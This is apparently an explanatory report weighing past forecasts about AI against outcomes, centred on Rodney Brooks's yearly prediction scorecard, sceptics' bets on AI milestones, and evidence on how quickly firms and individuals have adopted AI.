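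Kurzweil was least accurate about virtual reality, the subject of all five predictions for 2019 that the volunteers unanimously judged false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation apps for ordinary conversation did arrive by 2019, but only in the last few years before the deadline.

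Some of his other predictions may also have been early rather than wrong. Readers of the 2019 results suggested that his predictions for 2009 were mostly true by 2019. That could mean that everything happens ten years later than he expected, in which case most of the 2019 list should be true in 2029. It could also mean that everything takes twice as long as he expected, counting from 1999, which would move the 2019 list to 2039.

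## How have the sceptics' own dated predictions fared?

Among people who doubt the big claims about AI, Rodney Brooks has kept one of the longest public records of dated predictions. He is a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published predicted dates for 43 developments in cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050.

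Brooks (2018) made three kinds of claim about when a development would happen: "by" a given year, "no earlier than" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. Some developments have two or three dates, for example one for a laboratory demonstration and another for a product, so the list contains 53 dates.

He based the dates on how much of each technology already existed. Electric cars share most of their parts with ordinary ones, so he thought they might spread fairly soon. Hyperloop, a scheme to send passenger capsules through tubes at very high speed, needed dozens of inventions that nobody had demonstrated, so he did not expect it in his lifetime.

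Each year Brooks colours the predicted dates he can now judge: green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic, and blue if he was too optimistic. In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He found this ironic, since many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

Taken literally, a no-earlier-than date is wrong only if the event happens sooner. But Brooks seems to treat his dates partly as estimates of when things will happen. In July 2026 he wrote that his dates for home robots, no earlier than 2030 and 2035, were "in real danger" because nobody had shown even a laboratory version.

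### The robotics and AI predictions

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Asimov's laws are science-fiction rules for robots.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics discuss the limits of deep learning | by 2017 | right |
| The technical press reports those limits | by 2018 | right |
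| The popular press says the era of deep learning is over | by 2020 | right |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | no earlier than 2021 | too pessimistic |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | no earlier than 2023, by 2027 | right: language models, in 2023 |
| Press and researchers move on from the Turing test and Asimov's laws | no earlier than 2022 | right |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | no earlier than 2030, by 2040 | open |
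| A robot that can get around almost any American home | demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | right about the demonstration, the rest open |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | no earlier than 2028 | right, called early |
| A robot that carries a package from the vehicle into the house | demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use 2028 | right about both, the second called early |
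| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't repeat itself | demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | too optimistic |
| An AI with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | no earlier than 2030 | open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | no earlier than 2048 | open |
| A robot that understands its own existence as a six-year-old understands people | not in his lifetime | open |

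The first three rows are about what people write, not what AI can do. Brooks noted in 2018 that the first was already happening. In 2021 he counted the third as correct because outlets such as *The Economist* had recognised that deep learning was oversold, which is a much weaker claim than that its era was over.

Brooks's predictions about physical robots look much better. He says no laboratory has shown a robot that comes close to a nine-year-old's ability to climb out of a van, carry a light package up unfamiliar steps and put it down in a dark porch. He had hoped that one would have by now. Nor can any robot safely lift a frail person out of bed and help them wash and use the toilet. By comparison, the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within six years. But Brooks alone judges his predictions, and he dismisses companies' videos of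 humanoid robots at home as staged on tidy film sets.

Brooks was arguably too hard on himself when he marked his prediction about a conversational agent as a miss. He reasoned that language models keep no memory beyond the text they are given, and said they would need something like a person's memory of past events. But ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025, so a generous judge might have passed the prediction. Brooks tends to choose the reading in which AI has achieved less, even when, as here, it counts against his own prediction.

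The agent is also the only item in the table about what AI can do with language. Brooks gave no date for AI writing an essay, passing an exam, proving a theorem or producing working code, so his scorecard could stay mostly green while AI learned to do these things.

### Seven early verdicts

In July 2026 Brooks decided seven predictions before their dates. Six were no-earlier-than claims, and he counted all six as right:

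- driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities (2028)
- a city closing a sizeable area to human drivers (2027)
- electric cars reaching 30 percent of American sales (2027)
- robots that help elderly people (2028)
- robots that deliver packages into the house (2028)
- regular orbital flights for paying customers (2027)

Only the seventh prediction required something to happen in order to be right. It was that companies would be flying customers to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. He counted it as wrong because one of the two companies was between generations of spacecraft and the other had paused its flights for two years to work on a Moon lander.

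Most of the early verdicts are safe. Electric cars made up less than 8.5 percent of American sales in 2025, so they won't reach 30 percent in 2026. The taxi verdict is less certain than it looked in July. Brooks expected Waymo to end the year in ten cities and thought it couldn't grow fivefold, to 50, in 2027. But Waymo had grown from five metropolitan areas to 15 by early October, and tripling again would take it to 45. He will probably still be right, but by a much smaller margin.

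### Forecasts that are hard to fail

A no-earlier-than forecast fails only if the event comes early, so it is correct even if progress is slow or nobody tries. The table sorts all 53 dates, including the seven that Brooks decided early. It uses his verdicts, except that a no-earlier-than date counts as correct if the event hadn't happened by then, even if he now thinks the date was too optimistic.

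| Kind of claim | Dates | Settled | Passed | Failed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier than a year | 36 | 24 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| By a year, or in a year | 11 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Not in his lifetime | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

About four-fifths of the dates are for predictions that something would not happen before then, and these have succeeded much more often than the others. The second row covers predictions that something would happen by a certain date. Of its six successes, the verdicts on press coverage and academic debate were generous or easy, and the one on the "next big thing" is disputed. Without those three, the row has three clear successes and three clear failures. One failure was the prediction that two American companies would have launched people into orbit by 2022. SpaceX did so in 2020, but Boeing didn't until June 2024.

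The 22 passes are also weak evidence of accurate timing. At least 13 of those events hadn't happened by July 2026, so Brooks would still have passed on them if he had written 2027 every time. Similarly, if one sceptic says "no earlier than 2028", another says "no earlier than 2050", and the event happens in 2060, both pass, although anyone who planned for 2028 would be ready 32 years too soon.

Brooks (2022) himself raised a similar doubt in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, where he asked whether he deserved credit for saying that something wouldn't happen for a while when nobody was working on it. He had predicted that motorways wouldn't get special lanes for driverless cars before 2021, and that cars wouldn't park themselves in garages with no people in them before 2023. Both ideas had seemed practical to him, but companies chose to build cars that needed no special lanes or garages.

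Brooks deserves credit where he predicted later dates than companies had promised. SpaceX had said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks said no earlier than 2026. His dates for driverless taxis were later than those of most car companies, and much closer to what happened. This is good evidence that he judged company promises better than the companies did, but it doesn't show that he could have predicted when the events would happen.

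### Hidden human help

Brooks (2025) added a fourth verdict, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened but rely on human help that companies don't advertise. He applied it to his prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this", though remote staff still advised the cars.

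In a note dated January 2019, long before Waymo opened in San Francisco, Brooks wrote that "truly driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". This suggests that his strict definition isn't an excuse invented after the event. He also complains that Waymo's cars often pick him up and drop him off some way from where he wants, so the service may not meet the other half of the prediction.

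The argument against Brooks is that Waymo's staff advise the cars rather than operate them. He has also applied his rule unevenly. In July 2026 he relaxed it for his prediction about 50 cities, which he expected to pass anyway, but not for his prediction for 2032, which the same concession would put in serious doubt. It seems fairest to call the 2032 prediction right under a strict definition and about eight years too pessimistic under the ordinary one.

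Brooks's prediction about flying cars avoids such disputes because he defined the term in advance. In 2018 he specified a vehicle that could drive anywhere a car can, and that someone in office clothes could fly after a few hours' training. Companies now use the name for electric helicopters without wheels, which clearly don't meet his definition.

### The "next big thing"

Brooks's best-known success is his prediction that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and had published papers. ChatGPT became famous in the winter of 2022 to 2023, and the paper introducing the transformer had come out in June 2017. Brooks (2024) called ChatGPT and its relatives the "indisputable next big thing" and marked his prediction as right. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*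 (2024) agreed.

But language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers. In January 2022 he named transformers as one of three candidates for the next big thing and noted that all three were derived from deep learning. He wrote that if that was all the field produced, he would be "terribly disappointed" and would probably have to give himself a bad grade. He also thought language models were far less important than people imagined. A year later he still expected the next big thing to come from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

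Brooks has a serious defence. In January 2018 a reader named Yann objected that deep learning wouldn't go away. Brooks replied that he meant the hype around it would burst, not that deep learning would disappear. He expected people to get excited soon about a new "poster child" for AI, which applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. He says he was predicting how fast ideas, hype and products spread, not what anyone would invent. He admits he had no idea the new poster child would be language models, and that he was lucky with the year.

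On that reading, he was right about the new poster child but wrong about the hype bursting, since language models brought deep learning more money and attention than ever. On the plain reading, nothing beyond deep learning has emerged yet, but he has until the end of 2027. By the standard he set in January 2022, he gets the bad grade because of language models.

Brooks also misjudged how long the excitement would last. In January 2024 he warned that there "may be yet another AI winter" soon, meaning a collapse in funding and interest. IFLScience's *The AI winter is coming in 2024, a top scientist predicts* (2024) made this sound more definite than it was. No winter came that year, and the combined revenue of three leading AI companies grew nearly fivefold in 2025.

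### Sceptics who named a test

Other sceptics named tasks that AI couldn't do, so their predictions were tested by progress that Brooks's list mostly didn't cover. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his university exams and graded its answers a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who researches AI forecasting, that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. Caplan had won all his settled public bets, often by betting against dramatic change.

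GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A on the same exam. The questions were already online, so Caplan tried a new exam, and GPT-4 got an A on that too. Two exams don't satisfy the terms of the bet, but only a few months into its six years, they left little doubt that Caplan would lose.

Scott Alexander, who graded the 2016 survey's milestones, took the optimistic side of another bet. In June 2022 image generators often muddled the parts of a scene, for example by putting the hat on the man instead of the cat. A reader calling himself Vitor doubted this would change soon. They agreed on five complicated scenes and gave AI until June 2025 to draw three of them correctly, with ten attempts at each.

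Alexander announced that he had won after only three months, using pictors from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that several details were wrong and that he had replaced the people with robots, because Google wouldn't let the system draw people. He withdrew the claim. In 2025 OpenAI's new image generator drew the scenes well enough for him to win the bet against Vitor, only a couple of months before the deadline. The date he chose was much less cautious than his early announcement had suggested.

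Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder claim in an interview in January 2022. He said that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, OpenAI's text models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. The models could have learned the answer from a transcript of the interview, but they could also answer variations with other objects. LeCun can still argue the narrower claim that describing what happens to the object is different from understanding the physics well enough to control a robot.

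In 2023 he gave a mathematical reason for expecting language models to fail. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of staying correct. With an error rate of 1 percent, a 500-token answer would have less than a 1 percent chance of being right. He predicted that nobody sensible would be using such models in five years.

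The formula is correct if errors are independent and the model can't recover from them. But models can correct their mistakes, and they make most of them at a few difficult points. The models that won gold at the 2025 mathematics olympiad wrote long proofs without a logical gap, which would be practically impossible under the formula if their error rate were anywhere near 1 percent. LeCun's five-year prediction runs until 2028, but there is little sign that people are about to abandon these models.

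### Gary Marcus's bets and predictions

In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of language models, offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks included understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. In 2024 he offered to bet $1 million against Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Musk accepted neither bet, though Marcus would very probably have won the second.

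Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these even if it can do the other seven. At those odds, Brundage should have been at least 91 percent sure of winning. Marcus needed only a 9 percent chance, so losing wouldn't show that he was overconfident.

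Most of Marcus's yearly predictions are about what will stay the same. In December 2022 he made seven about GPT-4, which hadn't come out yet, including that it would still make things up, that its reasoning would still be unreliable, and that it wouldn't be a general intelligence. The seventh was that language models would turn out to be only part of the eventual solution. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) judged that the first six had largely held for every model released in 2024 and that the seventh was still pending.

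The prediction is probably right, but it includes no error rate below which a model would count as reliable. A model could fulfil it whether it made things up in one answer in five or one in a thousand. The prediction therefore doesn't measure the progress that made GPT-4 good enough to get an A from Caplan.

Marcus (2025) made similar predictions in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. He expected no human-level general AI that year, no humanoid robot that could run a household, and AI agents that companies would hype but that would remain unreliable outside narrow uses. The first two predictions held, and the third held for most kinds of work, though less well for coding. But predicting no change over a single year is usually safe. One of his riskier predictions was that 2023 would bring the first death publicly linked to a chatbot. In March of that year, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide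 of a man who had spent weeks confiding in one.

Marcus says he was "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big round of funding, but it got one that valued the company at more than $150 billion. A year later it was worth $500 billion. Some of his examples of what language models can't do no longer hold either. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, and GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was dead. Two years later, Alexander found that a newer version could handle some of the problems that the original had failed.

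### Robots, language and code

The sceptics were most accurate about machines that work in the physical world. Brooks was right that household robots, delivery robots and robot carers would take longer than their makers promised, and he was more realistic than most car companies about driverless taxis. Marcus was also right that unreliability would slow the use of AI agents in most jobs.

The sceptics were much less accurate about language, mathematics and code. Caplan and LeCun named tasks that AI mastered within months, and Marcus mostly named weaknesses without saying how quickly they might shrink. Brooks wrote in 2018 that AI would for a long time consist of "point solutions", each good at one thing, but the same language models now write essays, prove theorems and fix software. In January 2026 Brooks acknowledged real progress in coding assistants, but called it a narrow field.

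Brooks has since made five predictions for the decade to 2036. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", which is too vague to score reliably. The head of one humanoid robot company has made a more testable prediction, that humanoid robots will be in 10 percent of American households by 2030.

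## Why can AI abilities arrive early and their use arrive late?

Brooks thinks people misjudge when technologies will arrive because they confuse several processes that run at very different speeds. After a laboratory shows that something is feasible, companies still have to build a product around it, make the product reliable and persuade customers to change how they work. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how quickly laboratories will advance while overestimating how quickly customers will adopt the results.

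### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, gave rough durations for three of the four processes he distinguishes.

| Process | Duration | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | neural networks, from a 1943 model of neurons to language models |
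| Publicity | no figure, but fast | AI agents, absent from San Francisco's bus advertisements in mid-2025 and on nearly all of them a year later |
| Deployment at scale, starting from a well-engineered product | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, which dates from 1991 and which Microsoft took up in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | over 50 years of deployment at scale | household electricity, shipping containers |

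Adoption can be much slower than progress in the laboratory, where improvements can follow a solid result every six months or so. People who see that pace may expect adoption to match it. Brooks's earlier post *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes an idea that he and two French researchers had independently in 1985, which lets a robot correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. The idea took about 30 years to become practical, partly because it needed cheap chips that manufacturers later developed for deep learning.

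These durations depend heavily on which start and end dates Brooks chooses. Language models took about 80 years counting from 1943, but only five counting from the 2017 transformer paper to ChatGPT. The year Microsoft accepted Linux is a late endpoint, because Microsoft sold Linux's main rival. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every one of his examples. His reply is a fair warning about wishful thinking, but it isn't evidence about how fast people adopt things now.

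### From method to widespread use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between new methods, applications built on them, adoption by individuals or firms, and diffusion, in which use spreads more widely and organisations, laws and habits adjust. In software, a language model is a method and a code editor that uses it is an application. A programmer who starts using the editor has adopted it, and diffusion may require companies to reorganise their teams around it.

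In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if methods improve very quickly. A new benchmark record or a disappointing model therefore isn't evidence for or against their view. When interest in their essay rose after the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in 2025, they called this strange.

Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

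Products can also work much less well in practice than in testing. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been detecting cases that doctors had already identified.

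Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they tend to write questions about exams. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, on a question about exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. AI could meet that standard without changing anyone's job. If most forecasts with clear outcomes are about methods, where progress has been fastest, AI will seem further ahead of expectations in the forecasting record than it is in actual use.

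In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, forecast both AI technology and its effects on society through 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say those about society were mostly wrong even in direction, which he has conceded. He is only one forecaster, and his opponents in a debate are judging him, but the result matches what their account predicts.

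This explanation works less well for robots. The 2016 survey's laundry milestone was also late, and slow adoption by customers can't be the reason, because the milestone was about whether the task was feasible.

### A small error rate over many steps

LeCun's formula for tokens also applies to the steps of a task. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

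| Success at each step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The system in the top row would score 90 percent on a benchmark of ten-step tasks, but it would fail nearly two thirds of the 100-step jobs a company gave it. To handle jobs ten times as long with the same success rate, it has to make about a tenth as many errors per step. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap", and consider it a major obstacle to useful agents.

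The gap between what a model can sometimes do and what it can do reliably could be large. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. If errors come at a steady rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

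But real systems can correct some of their mistakes. If the 99 percent system notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, it performs like the 99.9 percent system and finishes 90 percent of 100-step tasks. A moderate improvement in error correction can therefore make an unusable product useful rather suddenly, so the arithmetic doesn't imply that use must always come slowly.

An unreliable system can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a person needs *T* minutes to do a job and *C* minutes to check the AI's attempt, and does the job themselves whenever the attempt fails. The average time with AI is *C* + (1 − *p*)*T*, where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Using AI therefore saves time on average only if *p* is greater than *C*/*T*.

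Suppose an AI has a 37 percent chance of successfully doing a job that takes a person 60 minutes, and the person checks its work and does the job themselves if it fails. If the check takes 10 minutes, the person spends 48 minutes on average, which saves 12. If it takes 40 minutes, the average is 78 minutes, which is longer than doing the job without AI. Programmers can often test code in seconds, while a lawyer may need almost as long to check a legal filing as to write it, so programmers could use a model every day that would waste a lawyer's time.

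### How many firms use AI?

The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 5.4 percent the following February (Fortune, 2024). It was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

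These figures exaggerate the growth, because in November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any business function", which includes drafting emails. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share still grew by 68 percent under the old wording in the year to September 2025.

Businesses have forecast their own adoption quite well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to be using AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Slightly more than 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 19.8 percent were using it in early May. These businesses were forecasting only six months ahead, and they knew their own budgets and staff.

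How widespread AI seems depends on whether one counts firms, workers, individuals or working hours. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that firms using AI accounted for a much larger share of workers than of firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks individuals, many of whom use AI only at home. The table compares these figures with an estimate based on working hours that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

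| What is counted, in the United States | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at work or at home | May 2026 | 62% | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| People who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Firms using AI, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms using AI, each counted equally | early May 2026 | 19.8% | U.S. Census Bureau |
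| Working hours in which people use generative AI | August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% | Knight First Amendment Institute |

Even among the firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions.

Larger companies have gone further with AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

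But only 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the year before. The share reporting a significant effect, worth at least 5 percent of earnings, was also flat at about 6 percent, which suggests that gains were not growing much at firms that already had some. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. These figures are respondents' own judgements, and McKinsey sells advice on how to adopt AI.

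The survey's respondents also overestimated how often AI would reduce workforces. In 2025, 32 percent expected it to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 about half that share reported that it had. This year 39 percent expect a reduction.

### From more code to more software

The most detailed evidence that large gains at one stage can shrink before they reach customers comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption may have been using it privately.

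The table gives the estimated effect of adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version made available to users.

| Measure of activity | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Proposed changes sent for review | 2.5 times |
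| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues say releases rose less because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither easily replaces the other.

A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let *A* be the amount of code AI supplies and *H* the human effort available to review it, both starting at 1 and with equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

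(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent, and any amount of code beyond that adds less than one percentage point in total. Doubling both *A* and *H* would double output. The limit of about 26 percent is tighter than the one set by Amdahl's law, which would let output double if AI took over half the work.

Customers may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But in the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data don't show which.

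The study wasn't an experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To guard against this, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI. Counting releases may also miss some gains, because one release can contain more improvements than another. And the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. In the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had built something with coding agents instead of buying it, and such in-house software would never appear in an app store.

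### The case that AI has spread quickly

By many measures, people have adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) compares it with household technologies such as electricity, which took about 40 years to reach 70 percent of American homes, and the telephone, which took about 60. The time to reach 70 percent fell from around 40 years for technologies introduced in 1900 to around 17 for those introduced in 2000.

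Epoch AI extended this trend to 2022 and calculated that a new technology should take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of the population and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. ChatGPT's weekly users equaled 10 percent of Americans after just under 2 years and 30 percent about six months later. ChatGPT therefore spread roughly four times as fast as the trend, which gives the trend a pace factor of about 0.24.

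ChatGPT also kept growing after the first burst of curiosity, from 110 million users in January 2024 to 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025. Revenue is better evidence of use than a count of users, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. The major AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in about two years, and in 2025 revenue grew much faster than AI Digest's respondents had forecast. Here the use of AI arrived early, contrary to the account of Brooks, Narayanan and Kapoor.

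Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most such figures measure access, or a first try, more than changes in how people work. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. But Instagram is of little use until your friends join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix charged a subscription. ChatGPT then took about another year to reach 200 million.

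They also note that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. The technology publisher O'Reilly put the share among paying users at under 7 percent. Comparisons with the personal computer have a similar problem, because computers were expensive and their buyers may have used them for many more hours than people use AI.

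Some of this argument is less persuasive now. The slowdown after the first 100 million users was temporary. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Use had been low at least partly because people had to pick the model from a menu, and OpenAI fixed that in about a year.

Evidence on how much each person uses AI is mixed. In October 2024 Sam Altman said OpenAI's systems were processing 50 times as much text as about a year earlier. The number of users had at most tripled, so Epoch AI estimates that use per person may have risen up to 20-fold, though longer answers could account for some of that. Gallup found that the share of people using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11 to 19 percent between 2023 and 2025. But Pew found little change between 2022 and 2024, and the share of ChatGPT users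 who paid fell from about 5.5 to 4 percent between January 2024 and April 2025.

Epoch AI's historical trend has weaknesses too. It includes only technologies that eventually reached 70 percent of homes, and the time those technologies took to reach the first 10 percent did not fall. It also compares households that owned a device with individuals who opened a website at least once a week.

Brooks's minimum of 20 years for software already looks wrong for individuals using chatbots, unless the years are counted from long before ChatGPT. It could still be right for companies reorganising their work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique written under the name oliviahelens, adds that even a slow transformation could be unlike any earlier one, so slow adoption wouldn't show that AI is a normal technology.

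### Hours and output

The two sides mostly cite measures of different things. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, matches each stage with a measure: benchmarks for methods, trials with professionals for applications, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final stage. Counts of users and firms can show that adoption was fast, but the claim that economic change takes decades is about the final stage.

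The share of working hours in which people use AI would be a better test than the share of people who have used it. In August 2024, people used AI in an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, with an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percent. The gain is a quarter of the share of hours, so the estimate assumes that AI makes each hour in which it is used about 25 percent more productive. If people used AI in 40 percent of working hours with the same benefit, the gain would be about 10 percent.

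A gain of that size within a few years would be strong evidence against Brooks, Narayanan and Kapoor. If users and revenue kept growing while hours and output hardly changed, that would strongly support them. The researchers would have to ask about hours in the same words every year and measure output by what customers receive, not by lines of code. So far, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but describes the evidence for whole economies as "early and mixed".

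## Does the expected date of human-level AI keep receding?

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have moved their expected date for human-level AI 19 years earlier since 2016. But on the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a weaker kind of general AI moved 16 months later in the 11 months to July 2026. If human-level AI were always twenty years away, as the old joke says, its expected date would move one year later every year, a slip rate of 1.

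### Forecasts before 2000

The best-known failed forecast came from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1957, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, after 40 years instead of 10, which gives that forecast a pace factor of about 4. Applying the same factor to Simon's 1965 forecast would move its date from 1985 to 2045, close to the date AI researchers now give, but one chess match is too little evidence to base a forecast on.

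Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may have made an even bolder prediction. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shakey, Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky said that Darrach had misquoted him.

| Who and when | Forecast | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | machines able to do any human work | 1985 |
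| I. J. Good, statistician, 1965 | a machine far more intelligent than any person, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | a machine with average human intelligence | 1978 |
| Most of Donald Michie's respondents, 1972 | human-level machines in 50 years or more | none |
| Vernor Vinge, novelist and mathematician, 1993 | superhuman intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 |
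| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | a machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 |

The first three forecasts failed, assuming Minsky made the one attributed to him, but they aren't typical of the whole period. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as likely to happen soon. Kurzweil's 2024 book still gave 2029, the same year he had forecast 25 years earlier, though he could still be wrong.

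### Are forecasts usually about twenty years ahead?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Of the 257 statements about the future of AI in the collection they used, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. They also found that forecasts that had already failed resembled those still open.

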